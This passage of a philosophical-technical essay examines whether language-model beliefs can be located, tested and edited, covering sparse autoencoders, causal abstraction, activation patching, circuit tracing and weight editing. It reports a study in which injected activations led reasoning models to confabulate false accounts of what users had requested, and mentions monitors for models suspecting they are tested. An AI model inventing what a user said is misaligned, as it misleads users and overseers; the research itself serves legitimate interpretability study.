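Suppose a network represents a town as 3 km east and 4 km north of a station. One researcher describes this state with those two numbers. Another uses the distance east, 3 km, and the length of the walk from the station along a grid of streets, 7 km. The two descriptions contain the same information. But if both researchers change the distance east to 5 km and keep their other number fixed, the first puts the town 4 km north of the station and the second puts it 2 km north. Each has changed only one item, so whether a change is selective depends on how the researcher divides up the state.

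### Dictionaries that disagree

A sparse autoencoder's dictionary depends partly on the random numbers that training starts from. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same model and text, in the same order, and changed only those starting numbers. They then paired each entry in one dictionary with its best match in another. A pair counted as shared if the two entries' directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical.

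Two dictionaries of about 32,000 entries for the small model Pythia 160M shared 42% of their entries. Two for Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 entries, shared 30%. Even with nine dictionaries for the Pythia model, about 35% of the entries in each had no counterpart in any of the others. Some of these unmatched entries were easy to interpret. One dictionary had an entry for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, but the entry paired with it in another dictionary responded to short strings of characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up a model's activity, but not a full list of the features the model uses.

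The way a network is divided also depends on the size of the dictionary. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and made of units that can't be divided further. When they moved entries from larger dictionaries into smaller ones, some improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionaries had been incomplete. The larger dictionaries had entries that could be divided further. For example, a small dictionary might describe colored shapes with six entries, three for colors and three for shapes, while a larger one uses nine, one for each combination. The larger dictionary needs only one active entry for a blue square instead of two, so training for sparsity favors it even if the model represents color and shape separately. Leask and colleagues found such entries by training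 a second autoencoder on the first one's dictionary. It split an entry for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

General entries can also disappear as a dictionary grows. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes how an entry for punctuation may split into separate entries for periods, commas and question marks, although the model may use the general concept. In other cases the general entry remains but no longer covers every example. Paulo and Belrose mention an entry for words that start with L, which may stay inactive for "lion" because "lion" has its own entry. Someone who relied on the general entry would wrongly conclude that the model did not represent the fact that "lion" starts with L.

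In a larger study, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found more agreement between dictionaries than Paulo and Belrose did, probably partly because their dictionaries were smaller and their test for a match was looser. They trained 96 dictionaries of about 16,000 entries on one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of the entries were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in 5% or fewer. Removing a number of stable entries damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Many of the unstable entries responded to fragments of spelling.

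Together, the unstable entries covered much the same region of the activation space in every run, so they were not just noise. Each dictionary divided that region differently. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data in which 20 of the 100 true features lay in a single plane. Their autoencoders reliably found the other 80 but not those 20. Longer training didn't eliminate the instability in GPT-2, where the unstable share leveled off at about 8%.

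They also built new dictionaries from the entries that recurred most often across runs. These were more stable and reconstructed the activity almost as well, though further training pushed some entries back toward less stable directions. Such a dictionary is a better basis for claims about a model than one from a single run. But agreement between runs of one method can reflect a bias they share, such as the tendency to learn "blue square" as one entry instead of "blue" and "square" separately. Still, stability does reflect something the trained model has learned, because hardly any entries were stable for a GPT-2 with random weights, even though automatic labeling could still produce plausible descriptions of its entries.

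Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, argue that some of the disagreement comes from looking for single directions. In Llama 3.1 8B, the activations for days of the week, temperatures and colors lie along curves and curved surfaces. Moving an activation smoothly from "Wednesday" to "Thursday" gradually changes the model's answers. A dictionary can cover such a curve with short overlapping pieces in many equally good ways. Bhalla and colleagues propose treating the whole curve or surface as the unit. This would make the results less arbitrary, but it would bring them closer to Lewis's map than to a list of separate beliefs.

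### What equal outputs guarantee

Statisticians ask a similar question about any model with hidden parts. A model is identifiable if what one can observe determines those parts, usually up to some harmless change such as a change of units. Formally, if two settings θ and θ′ produce the same probabilities, they must be equivalent:

p_θ = p_θ′ implies θ ~ θ′

Marconato, Weichwald and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, applied this idea to language models. A model's probability for the next token y after a text x is

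p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Z(x)

where f(x) is the model's final vector for the text, g(y) is a vector for the token, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. If f(x) is (2, 1) and g(y) is (1, 3), their product is 5. Doubling the first number in every text vector and halving it in every token vector gives (4, 1) and (0.5, 3), and the product is still 5. Two models can therefore agree on every probability while their vectors differ.

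Their theorem limits how much the vectors can differ. If two models give exactly the same probabilities, a linear transformation turns the output-relevant part of one model's vectors into that of the other. The rest of each vector can differ in any way. In both models, the whole vector is output-relevant if the models have the same number of dimensions and one of them meets the "diversity condition". A model meets this condition if its text vectors span the whole space and the differences between its token vectors do too.

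Therefore, if one model has certain linear properties, every model with the same probabilities has them too. Suppose one linear function can take a model's vector for any text and give the relevant part of its vector for that text followed by the question "Is the text written in English?" A linear probe can then read the model's answer before the question is added. If this linear relationship depends only on the output-relevant parts of the vectors, it holds for every model with the same probabilities. This helps with identification, because what a probe can read in this case does not depend on one model's internal coordinates.

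The theorem does not guarantee that two models with the same probabilities share every geometric property. The step from "lucky" to "luckiest" may be parallel to the step from "easy" to "easiest" in one model but only partly parallel in the other, and features at right angles in one may not be at right angles in the other. Yet researchers find parallel steps in many models, which suggests that the training method or the architecture restricts the geometry more than the theorem does. The theorem is also hard to apply to real models, because separately trained models almost never have exactly the same probabilities. It also covers only the final vectors, whereas standing beliefs would be in the weights.

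More information about the data can rule out more of the possible divisions. In *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) consider a general collection of data, such as pictures of objects, together with collections selected for certain concepts, such as pictures of dark red objects. They assume that each concept is a linear function of some hidden representation, that no basic concept is a combination of the others, and that different hidden states always produce different data. If the collections are varied enough, n + 2 of them are sufficient to recover n basic concepts, so twelve collections are enough for ten concepts. The result determines how strongly each concept is present in each item, apart from the choice of scale and zero point, but it doesn't determine the rest of the representation. It also requires somebody to choose the concepts and select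 the data first, which isn't done for a sparse autoencoder.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction adds evidence from interventions. Researchers propose a simple algorithm, match its variables to parts of the network's state, and check whether changing one of those parts affects the network's output in the same way that changing the matching variable affects the algorithm's output.

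Suppose a network sees two pairs of shapes and has to answer "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. A natural algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the results. If the left pair is two circles and the right pair is a star and a moon, the answer is "no". Researchers then run the network on a second input whose left pair does not match, and copy the state that supposedly represents whether the left pair matches from that run into the first. According to the algorithm, neither pair now matches, so the answer should change to "yes".

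The relevant state may be spread over many units. Distributed alignment search therefore learns a rotation of the activations, copies part of the rotated vector from one run to the other, and rotates the result back (*Bucketing the Good Apples*, 2026). Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) report in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that a network trained on this task matched the algorithm after such a rotation, although attempts to match the algorithm to sets of individual units had failed.

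The test loses its value if the matching can be arbitrarily complicated. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that any algorithm for a task can then be matched to any network that performs the task. The proof assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, that no layer loses information about the input, that every layer has some state leading to each possible answer, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order. Roughly, the matching can compute the input from the network's state, run the algorithm itself, and choose a state that leads to the algorithm's answer, so it performs computation that researchers attribute to the network.

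Their experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that could not do the task. In one task, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to name Juana. Language models with random weights can't do this, yet a complicated matching fitted them perfectly to an algorithm for it. The matching failed when the test sentences used new names. Linear matchings came close to a perfect fit only in the fully trained model.

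Geiger and colleagues compare this result to an older argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that almost any physical system carries out any computation if the standard is loose enough. They grant that networks implement a great many algorithms by such a standard, but they deny that each one explains what the network does. A good explanation also predicts new cases. For example, if a child compares pairs of shapes and faces by the natural algorithm, the child should also manage pairs of arrows. Simple matchings are more likely to pass this test because they use states that the rest of the network can easily read. I find this reply convincing, although it makes the right matching depend partly on which new cases we want to predict.

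Geiger and colleagues also discuss the requirement that a state be able to misrepresent something, which matters for false beliefs. Suppose the network wrongly treats one pair of different shapes as matching. A slightly odder algorithm with that mistake built in would fit the network perfectly, and the network would make no errors according to that algorithm. We can say the network misjudged the pair only if we prefer the simpler algorithm, even though it fits less well. Likewise, a wrong date for Schrems's birthday is a false belief only if the state is about his birthday and not, for example, an accurate record of which date tends to follow his name.

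Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found in *Parasite Features* that a simple matching can still mislead. For example, a model might represent a sentence's subject by two numbers. The first is −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, and nothing later in the model uses it. The second controls the verb, which is singular if the number is negative and plural if it is positive. "The man" is (−1, −1) and "the woman" is (1, −1), so both get "is". A researcher could also describe the state by the first number and the second minus the first, which for "the man" are −1 and 0. If the researcher then replaces the man's first number with the woman's and keeps the difference at 0, the state becomes (1, 1) and the model switches to "are". Gender seems to control the verb, but only because the researcher held the difference fixed instead of the second number.

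Sutter and colleagues found a linear matching with this effect in a real model, Pythia-1B, and proved that such matchings exist under fairly general conditions. A more worrying case involved a hypothesis that researchers had taken seriously, that Llama 3.1 8B carries a 1 from the units to the tens when it correctly adds 27 and 64. Researchers used a linear matching to find a two-dimensional part of the model's activity that seemed to represent the carried 1, since changing it could change the model's answer from 91 to 81. But removing that part lowered accuracy on such sums only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This is strong evidence that the model doesn't normally depend on it, though models can sometimes compensate for what researchers remove.

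### Rival interpretations

Philosophers encountered the same problem with people. In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "Gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit" or "undetached part of a rabbit", and either would fit everything the speaker says or would say if the rest of the translation were adjusted to match. Donald Davidson's "Belief and the Basis of Meaning" (1974) extended the problem to belief. People accept a sentence because of both what it means to them and what they believe, so an interpreter has to work out both at once.

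Beliefs and desires can be traded against each other in the same way. Suppose a model recommends screening a patient whenever

(odds of disease) × (cost of a missed case ÷ cost of unnecessary screening) > 1

If a model is undecided about a patient, it may think the probability of disease is 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4, and regard a missed case as four times as bad as a false alarm. Or it may think the probability is 50% and regard the two errors as equally bad. Multiplying all its odds by four and dividing the ratio of costs by four leaves every decision unchanged. Smolin and Wilder avoided much of this ambiguity by stating the costs in their questions and also asking for probabilities directly.

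*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a 2026 conference abstract, argues that this problem also affects Chalmers's thought logging. If several incompatible sets of beliefs and desires make equally good sense of a system, there may be no single sequence of thoughts to record, and the log will partly reflect its builder's choices. The abstract suggests either rejecting the view that a system's attitudes are whatever best makes sense of it, or justifying stricter constraints on interpretation.

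Looking inside the system adds evidence that Quine's linguist did not have, but that evidence also needs interpreting, as the trouble with dictionaries and matchings shows. A preference for simple matchings is one of the stricter constraints the abstract calls for, but the example of the carried 1 shows that it isn't strict enough by itself. In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), Lewis maintained that if the known constraints allowed two perfect but different interpretations of a person, that would only prove that philosophers had not yet found all the constraints. This is a reasonable attitude for a researcher, but it is not evidence that the missing constraints exist.

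Davidson thought much of the indeterminacy was harmless. If the numbers 1, 2 and 3 correctly describe how much someone values three options, so do −17, −2 and 13, because the gaps between them are also equal. The linear transformations in Marconato and colleagues' theorem are similarly harmless if we only want to know what a probe can read. Rival interpretations are a problem when they differ on something that matters, such as whether a model thinks it is being tested.

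### When agreement is enough

We can therefore say that a system definitely believes a proposition if it does so on every good interpretation. Where good interpretations differ, there may be no fact about whether the system believes the proposition. This would let us identify many beliefs without needing a unique list of them. It is unclear how many, because the studies of dictionaries compared features, most of which are not propositions.

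Predicting a model's answers requires even less, since two interpretations that predict the same answers are equally useful for that purpose. A safety monitor doesn't need a single correct decomposition either. If several different methods indicate that a model suspects it is being tested, that is good reason to investigate, even if the methods disagree about other things.

Showing that a network lacks a belief is harder than showing that it has one. Some researchers hope to list all of a model's features and then verify, for instance, that it will never lie. But a feature missing from one list may appear in another, so its absence from a single list is weak evidence that the model lacks it. This kind of verification needs a complete list, though not necessarily a unique one.

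Two engineers could both edit a model to give the right birthday for Schrems, but cause different side effects because they held different things fixed. They could settle this by agreeing in advance which other answers must not change, and they would not need a single correct way to divide the network into beliefs. But to claim that the model reached a conclusion because of one belief and not another, they would have to show that the model itself uses their division. Matching states to beliefs can make a state look like a cause even when the model never normally uses it.

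## Does a particular belief do work in a particular inference?

Ramsey, Stich and Garon argued that it makes no sense to ask which stored proposition Network A had used, because everything in the network acted at once. Researchers can test this question by experiment in a transformer. They look for a state that may represent each premise, change one of these states during a single run, and check whether the conclusion changes as the altered premise requires.

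Suppose a model reads that the village hotel is closed and that the morning train is out of service, and concludes that the butler is lying. Either premise would be enough. Researchers could change the state for one premise to its opposite, such as "the hotel is open", and measure how strongly the model still favors the conclusion:

| Premise changed | If the model used only the hotel | If it used only the train | If it used both |
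|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel | Drops the conclusion | Keeps it | Keeps it, perhaps less firmly |
| Train | Keeps it | Drops it | Keeps it, perhaps less firmly |
| Both | Drops it | Drops it | Drops it |

A result that matched any one column would support separately active beliefs, because it would show which premise the model used. If changing the hotel state always changed what the model took to be true about the train as well, that would be evidence against them. Changing the hotel state should also change other inferences about the hotel in sensible ways. Otherwise, the state might only make the model more likely to produce the word "lying".

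Stich's objection about backup causes applies here too, because a model's later layers might fall back on the other premise. But in a model, unlike in a person, researchers can hold the hotel premise's contribution at its value from the original run while they change the train premise. If the model didn't use the hotel premise in the original run, it can't start using it when the train premise changes.

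### Activation patching

Researchers usually change a state by activation patching. They run a model on two prompts and store the activations from both. They then run the first prompt again, replace the activation at a chosen layer and token with the one from the second prompt, and let the rest of the model compute as usual.

The patch's effect is the reduction in the gap between the model's scores for two answers, divided by the original gap. If the model originally scores "lying" 4 points above "truthful", and the patch leaves it 1 point below, the effect is (4 − (−1))/4 = 1.25. An effect of 0 means the patch left the gap unchanged, 1 means it closed the gap, and anything higher means it reversed the order.

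The Othello experiments, first described by Li and colleagues in 2022, were an early success for interventions of this general kind. A player in Othello may place a tile only where it traps the opponent's tiles in a straight line. The tile whose color the researchers changed inside the network therefore matters for some moves and not others, much as a premise matters for only some conclusions. But the researchers knew to look for the board's 64 squares, and no comparable list exists for a language model.

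### The state containing Dallas

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". The model might have worked out that the state was Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might have memorized a link from Dallas to Austin.

Researchers tested whether a language model uses the belief that Dallas is in Texas when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They trained a transcoder with 30 million features to stand in for the model's feed-forward layers, then graphed how the features active for this prompt affected one another. In the graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to make "Austin" a more likely answer.

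The graph describes the stand-in, so the researchers tested it by intervening on Claude itself. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but had little effect on the ones that prepare the model to name a capital. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened those and left the "Texas" features mostly unchanged. When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features found with a prompt about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento".

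This is good evidence that an intermediate judgment, that the state is Texas, contributed to the answer. General damage to the model would not explain why it named the capital of the substituted state. But the graph also contained a direct route from Dallas to Austin. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that researchers from several organizations later found both routes in the smaller Gemma-2-2B. When a model uses both routes, there is no single route to identify, just as there would be no single premise to identify if Clouseau had used both of his. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues found parallel routes of some kind for almost every prompt they investigated.

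Such accounts cover only part of what a model does. The researchers gained satisfying insight from the graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) measured this coverage on a smaller model with 18 layers. When they replaced its feed-forward layers with features, the most likely next token stayed the same for 50% of the test prompts. In graphs that also included the replacement's errors, features accounted for about 80% of the input to the most important parts, but only 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt entirely through features.

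The graphs also treat the model's attention as fixed. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to features that marked option B as correct, but did not show how the model had connected 1945 with the question. An inference that depends on where the model attends can therefore be missing from the graph.

### One premise in two inferences

A state that represents a premise should have different effects in different inferences. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) describes a test of this on Gemma-2-27B, which had to continue lists that paired places with their country's telephone code or capital, without naming the country. After "Shenzhen, 86. Nantes, 33. Oshawa," the next item should be Canada's code. After "Lausanne, Bern. Okinawa, Tokyo. Florence," it should be Rome.

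The researchers copied the output of two attention heads from the first prompt into the second. The model then gave substantial probability to "Ottawa", so the heads had apparently carried something like "Canada", which the model used to answer a different question. If the heads had carried the answer to the first prompt, the copied output should have pushed the model toward a number.

In a larger test, they patched from prompts about universities and telephone codes into prompts about cities and capitals. Before the patch, the substituted country's capital typically ranked hundreds or thousands of places down the model's list. Afterward, it was in the top ten at least 73% of the time and first more than 40% of the time. That is a large effect for two heads, although the model often still ranked another answer first. The 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma had a weaker and noisier form of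 the same mechanism.

Researchers who intervene too late in a model's reasoning may also conclude that a premise did nothing when the model had already used it. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) examines models that do their intermediate reasoning in vectors instead of written words. Copying the state for an intermediate result from one problem into another produced the first problem's answer in 90.1% of cases at the start of this reasoning, but in only 0.5% by the fifth step.

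### What Bob thinks is in the cup

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, gave a language model stories in which two characters each fill a container. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model has to say what one of them believes a container holds, and should answer "unknown" if that character couldn't have seen it being filled.

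They proposed that the model answers by what they call a lookback. It puts matching marks on two tokens, so that the later token can find the earlier one and retrieve the information there. In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the process for a question about Carla and the cup has four steps:

1. The model marks each character, container and drink as first or second in the story.
2. It copies the marks for Carla and the cup to the token "coffee".
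3. At the end of the question, it uses the same two marks to find the matching drink, and retrieves the mark "second drink".
4. It uses that mark to retrieve the word "coffee".

To test the last two steps, they used another story in which Carla comes first and her drink is tea. They copied the vector at the final token from this story into the original one. Copying it after layer 56 changed the answer from "coffee" to "tea" in all 80 cases. Copying it between layers 34 and 52 changed the answer to "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The proposed mechanism predicts this, because at those layers the vector contains only the mark "first drink", and the first drink in the original story is beer.

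The closest match to the Clouseau experiment changes one premise, that Bob can see what Carla does. If he can't, the model answers "unknown" when asked what he believes is in the cup. Prakash and colleagues took the activations for the sentence about what Bob can see from a story in which he can see Carla, and put them into a story in which he can't. When they did this between layers 10 and 23, the model named the drink, as it should if Bob could see Carla.

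From layer 24 to layer 31, patching that sentence alone no longer worked, and neither did patching only the question and answer tokens, but patching both together worked. The model was probably matching a mark in one place against a mark in the other, so changing only one broke the match. Someone who had patched only the sentence at these layers would have wrongly concluded that the inference didn't use the premise.

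These results are unusually precise, but they come from simple template stories, with 80 cases per experiment, and the model already answered the questions about them correctly. The prompt also contained all the premises. Since the stories are fiction, the model may have been supposing rather than believing that Bob could see Carla, though supposing something also involves drawing conclusions from it.

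### A false belief about the request

Ou (2026), in *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, changed what models took their task to be. A model might receive the prompt "Write a haiku about a cellphone." Ou had earlier recorded the model's activations at the end of a prompt that asked for a haiku about a quark, and removed the part that such prompts have in common. Ou added the remainder, v, to the activations h at the last few positions of the cellphone prompt, across a range of layers:

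h ← h + v

Nothing was added while the model wrote its answer, and the text of the prompt stayed the same.

Ou tested six open reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, using eight pairs of topics. Asked to quote their request word for word, the models gave the injected topic in 47 of 48 combinations of model and topic. Two models usually ran out of space before finishing a haiku. The other four wrote about the injected topic in 95 of 96 attempts, and warnings in the prompt made little difference:

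| Warning in the prompt | Only the injected topic | Both topics | Only the true topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| States the true topic | 92% | 5% | 3% |
| Asks the model to reread the request | 77% | 13% | 4% |
| "Something is off" | 80% | 10% | 4% |

The models often detected the conflict and explained it away. One wrote that the user had first asked for a quark and then corrected this to antibiotics, although the user had never mentioned antibiotics. In a sample of 72 responses by one model to warnings, 29% falsely described something the user had done, and the rest only asserted the injected topic. A person independently coded 24 of these responses, and the labels matched the automatic ones in 21 cases.

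In belief revision terms, the injected belief acted as though it were highly entrenched, since the models kept it and gave up the assumption that the user meant what the prompt said. An ordinary request was much less entrenched. When Ou asked for the injected topic in plain text and added a warning that named the other topic, the model followed the warning in six of eight cases.

Ou may have changed only what the models were inclined to write, or how they read the prompt. Ou's best evidence against this comes from a version in which the request and the warning came first and the injection affected only a later, neutral instruction. The model still misquoted the topic in seven of eight cases. This makes a simple misreading less likely, since the tokens that named the true topic were untouched. But a strong inclination to write about quarks would still explain the haiku and perhaps the misquotation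 too. Even in the responses to warnings where the quotation mentioned the true topic, the haiku failed to follow it 92% of the time.

The injection changed the topic of the models' answers, but they still wrote haiku as the user had asked. The injected topic's words received an average probability of 0.84 at each position in the answer, compared with 0.05 when Ou injected a different topic. Ou did not check whether unrelated beliefs stayed the same, however, and the injection sometimes kept the models from quoting the request exactly, as instructed. When Ou injected an instruction to write in French, the model wrongly concluded that an English warning had been in French. The experiment shows that one altered state can guide a model's reasoning, answer and account of its task together, but it does not show that Ou changed only one belief.

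Most of the tests also used a single kind of task, and an ordinary chat model showed the effect only weakly. The effect may depend on how these models learned to reason.

### States the model would never enter by itself

A patch can put a model into a state that no prompt would produce, and the result may reveal little about how the model normally works. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily this happens. Suppose a layer's natural states all lie within a circle of radius 1. Taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. They found that three common methods move activations away from their natural range, including the one that Feng and Steinhardt used to swap tags.

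Some of these departures are harmless, because later layers ignore the difference. Others can mislead. Grant and colleagues describe a small network with a unit that adds the first two numbers in a state, subtracts the last two, and is active only if the result is positive. For every natural state, the result is zero or less. One natural state of class B is (0, 0, 1, 0). Adding the average difference between classes A and B gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), for which the result is

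0.5 + 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5

The network now answers "A", as the researcher hoped, but only because of a unit that is never active in normal use.

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that interventions at two neighboring tokens moved the activations about equally far from normal, but only those at one token had much effect on the model's stated confidence. This makes general disruption an unlikely explanation of the effect. It doesn't rule out a hidden pathway like the one in Grant and colleagues' example, which could exist at one token and not at the other.

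Another response is to keep the changed states closer to natural ones. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) found that moving activations in a straight line tended to produce predictions that didn't match the intended distribution, and that moving them along the curve where natural activations lay worked better. Grant and colleagues trained their method for finding the relevant directions with a penalty for unnatural states. This reduced the divergence from natural states without reducing accuracy, but they still have no general way to tell harmful divergence from harmless divergence.

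The objection that these interventions produce unnatural activations is more serious for some experiments than for others. Prakash and colleagues copied whole vectors that the model had produced for similar stories, so each vector was natural even if the combination was not. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues suppressed features by setting them to negative multiples of their normal values, which is much less natural. Ou accepts that the injected activations lie outside the model's natural range. This weakens the evidence about how a model normally forms a true belief about its task more than the evidence that it can act on a false one.

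### Association or inference

One state can lead to another in the expected way without the step being an inference. Someone who was sick after eating lutefisk may feel ill at the smell of it, even after learning that the cause was poison someone had put in it. The smell causes the nausea by association, and the person has not inferred anything. In *How LLMs Might Think*, Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) argue that if language models think at all, they probably think only by association.

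Their test is whether reasons can change a mental step. If reasons can't, but repeated exposure or reward and punishment can, the step is probably an association. They compare further training on text to extinction, as when a dog stops salivating at a bell that no longer comes with food. They compare training on human ratings to counterconditioning, which attaches a good or bad value to a response. Settings such as the randomness of the output don't act on any particular step.

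That leaves conversation, which looks like giving the model reasons. Gottlieb and colleagues argue that a reason can move a thinker only if the thinker believes it. A model's beliefs would be in its weights, and conversation doesn't change the weights, so in their view it can't give the model a new belief to reason from.

This reply overstates the importance of storage. People with severe amnesia can follow an argument and draw a conclusion from something they have just heard, even if they will not remember it later. They reason from an active judgment without forming a lasting belief. A model's activations could play the same role as such a judgment, and Gottlieb and colleagues themselves count active judgments as thoughts.

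The lookback experiments are also hard to explain by association between particular contents. Nothing in the story about Carla's tea links it to beer, yet patching in the mark "first drink" produced "beer". The same procedure works with different names and drinks, so it looks more like following a rule. But the shortcut from Dallas to Austin could easily be an association. Models probably do both, sometimes for the same answer.

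Ou's results are also mixed. The models kept to the injected topic despite good reasons to drop it, much as nausea persists after a person learns about the poison. But one of them usually followed a correction to a request made in plain text, so reasons could sometimes change its steps.

### From active judgments to standing beliefs

When Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues replaced "Texas" with "California", they changed an active judgment. Claude's weights stayed the same, including whatever they stored about where Dallas is. Claude answered "Sacramento", which suggests that the new judgment led it to use a different piece of stored knowledge, but the experiment didn't identify that knowledge in the weights or test whether it was separate from the rest.

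The shortcut makes the standing belief harder to test. If someone removed Claude's belief that Dallas is in Texas, the direct link might still produce "Austin", much as GPT-2 could still name Tiger Woods after Christensen and Smith weakened its link from Woods to golf. The unchanged answer would not show that the belief had played no part before. A better test would include questions less likely to have memorized answers, such as whether someone driving from Dallas to a small town in Oklahoma has to cross a state line. If the belief normally contributes to such inferences, removing it should change those answers too. Activation patching can't establish this by itself, because it leaves the weights unchanged and its effect ends with the run.

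## Can one belief be changed while unrelated beliefs stay the same?

To change a standing belief, engineers have to change the model's weights. The two main methods are to calculate a change to a few weight matrices and to train the model further on text in which the new belief is true. Further training has come much closer to changing a belief together with its consequences.

### Rewriting one fact in the weights

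*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), the best-known direct editing method. ROME represents a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as the Space Needle, "is in the city of", and Seattle. An edit keeps the subject and relation but changes the object, for example to Paris.

To find out where a model recalls a fact, they used causal tracing, which takes three runs:

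1. The model reads "The Space Needle is in the city of", and the researchers store its activations.
2. They add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" and run the prompt again. The model now usually gets the answer wrong.
3. They repeat the noisy run, but restore the original activation at one token and one layer.

The more the restored activation raises the probability of "Seattle", the more it matters for recalling the fact. Across 1,000 statements, the noise lowered GPT-2 XL's probability for the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the activation at the last token of the subject's name in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, feed-forward layers mattered more than attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model retrieve a subject's properties when the model processes the last token of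 the subject's name.

ROME treats one of these layers as a memory, in which a matrix W turns a key for the subject into a value that contains its properties. The researchers calculate the key k by averaging the layer's activity at the subject's last token over various texts. They then search for a value v that makes the model answer "Paris" but hardly affects how it completes "The Space Needle is a". The new matrix is

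W′ = W + r(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

where r = v − Wk is the correction that the old value needs. The matrix C, estimated from Wikipedia text, records how heavily other keys use each direction. W′ turns k into exactly v, but it also changes the value for any other key q, by r times (kᵀC⁻¹q)/(kᵀC⁻¹k).

Suppose a layer has ten other keys. To keep the arithmetic simple, nine of them are (1, 0) and one is (0, 1). An engineer edits a fact whose key is (1, 1). The table gives the share of the correction that spills over to the other facts:

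| Method | Each of the nine facts | The tenth fact |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring C | 50% | 50% |
| ROME | 10% | 90% |
| Protecting only the nine | 0% | 100% |

ROME protects the direction that most facts use, at the expense of the tenth. The last row illustrates a later method, which Fang, Jiang and colleagues introduced in *AlphaEdit* (2024). They estimate the keys to protect, K₀, from 100,000 Wikipedia facts, find the directions that these keys hardly use, and confine the edit to those directions, called the null space. If Δ is the change and P projects it onto the null space, then

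(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

and the layer returns the same value as before for every protected key. The guarantee does not cover facts outside the sample, such as the tenth fact in the example. If the engineer protected all ten, there would be no unused direction left and the edit would be impossible.

After 2,000 edits with AlphaEdit, Llama 3 8B favored the new answer 98.9% of the time, compared with 64.4% after the same number of edits with ROME. But despite the guarantee, the AlphaEdit edits also damaged many beliefs about closely related subjects. On questions about those subjects, whose answers should not have changed, the model's score fell from 89.5% to 67.9%.

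Suresh and Hariharan confirmed most of these results in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026), but found that the method's advantage was not consistent across newer models. Performance was stable up to 3,000 edits and declined after about 5,000. Many edits also harmed the models' general abilities and their handling of unsafe requests.

### Where a fact is and where to edit it

If editing a certain layer changes a fact, that does not necessarily mean the fact is stored there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this inference in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). They used causal tracing to locate 652 facts in the model GPT-J, then tried to edit each fact at different layers.

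The location that tracing gave for a fact barely helped predict where an edit would work. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in ROME's success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%. ROME worked best at layer 6, even though tracing placed many facts well before or after that layer. ROME was also over 96% successful at every other layer tested except the last.

Some of the odd behavior of edited models would make sense if an edit overrides a belief instead of replacing it. All layers write to the same residual stream, so a strong new signal for "Paris" from layer 6 could outweigh a signal for "Seattle" still coming from layer 17. The edited model would then give the new answer while keeping the old association. Other explanations are possible.

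### Which other beliefs should change

An edit should spread to the consequences of the new belief and stop there. If OpenAI corrected ChatGPT's belief about Schrems's date of birth, the following should happen:

| Question | Answer after the edit |
|---|---|
| When was he born? (in German) | Changes |
| How old is he? | Changes |
| What does he campaign for? | Stays the same |
| When was another campaigner born? | Stays the same |

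In *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021), Hase, Kozareva and colleagues proposed measuring wanted and unwanted changes separately, since an overall count of changed answers would mix them up. In one example, a model is edited to answer that a viper is a vertebrate. It should then also answer that a viper has a brain, but its answer on whether vipers are venomous should not change.

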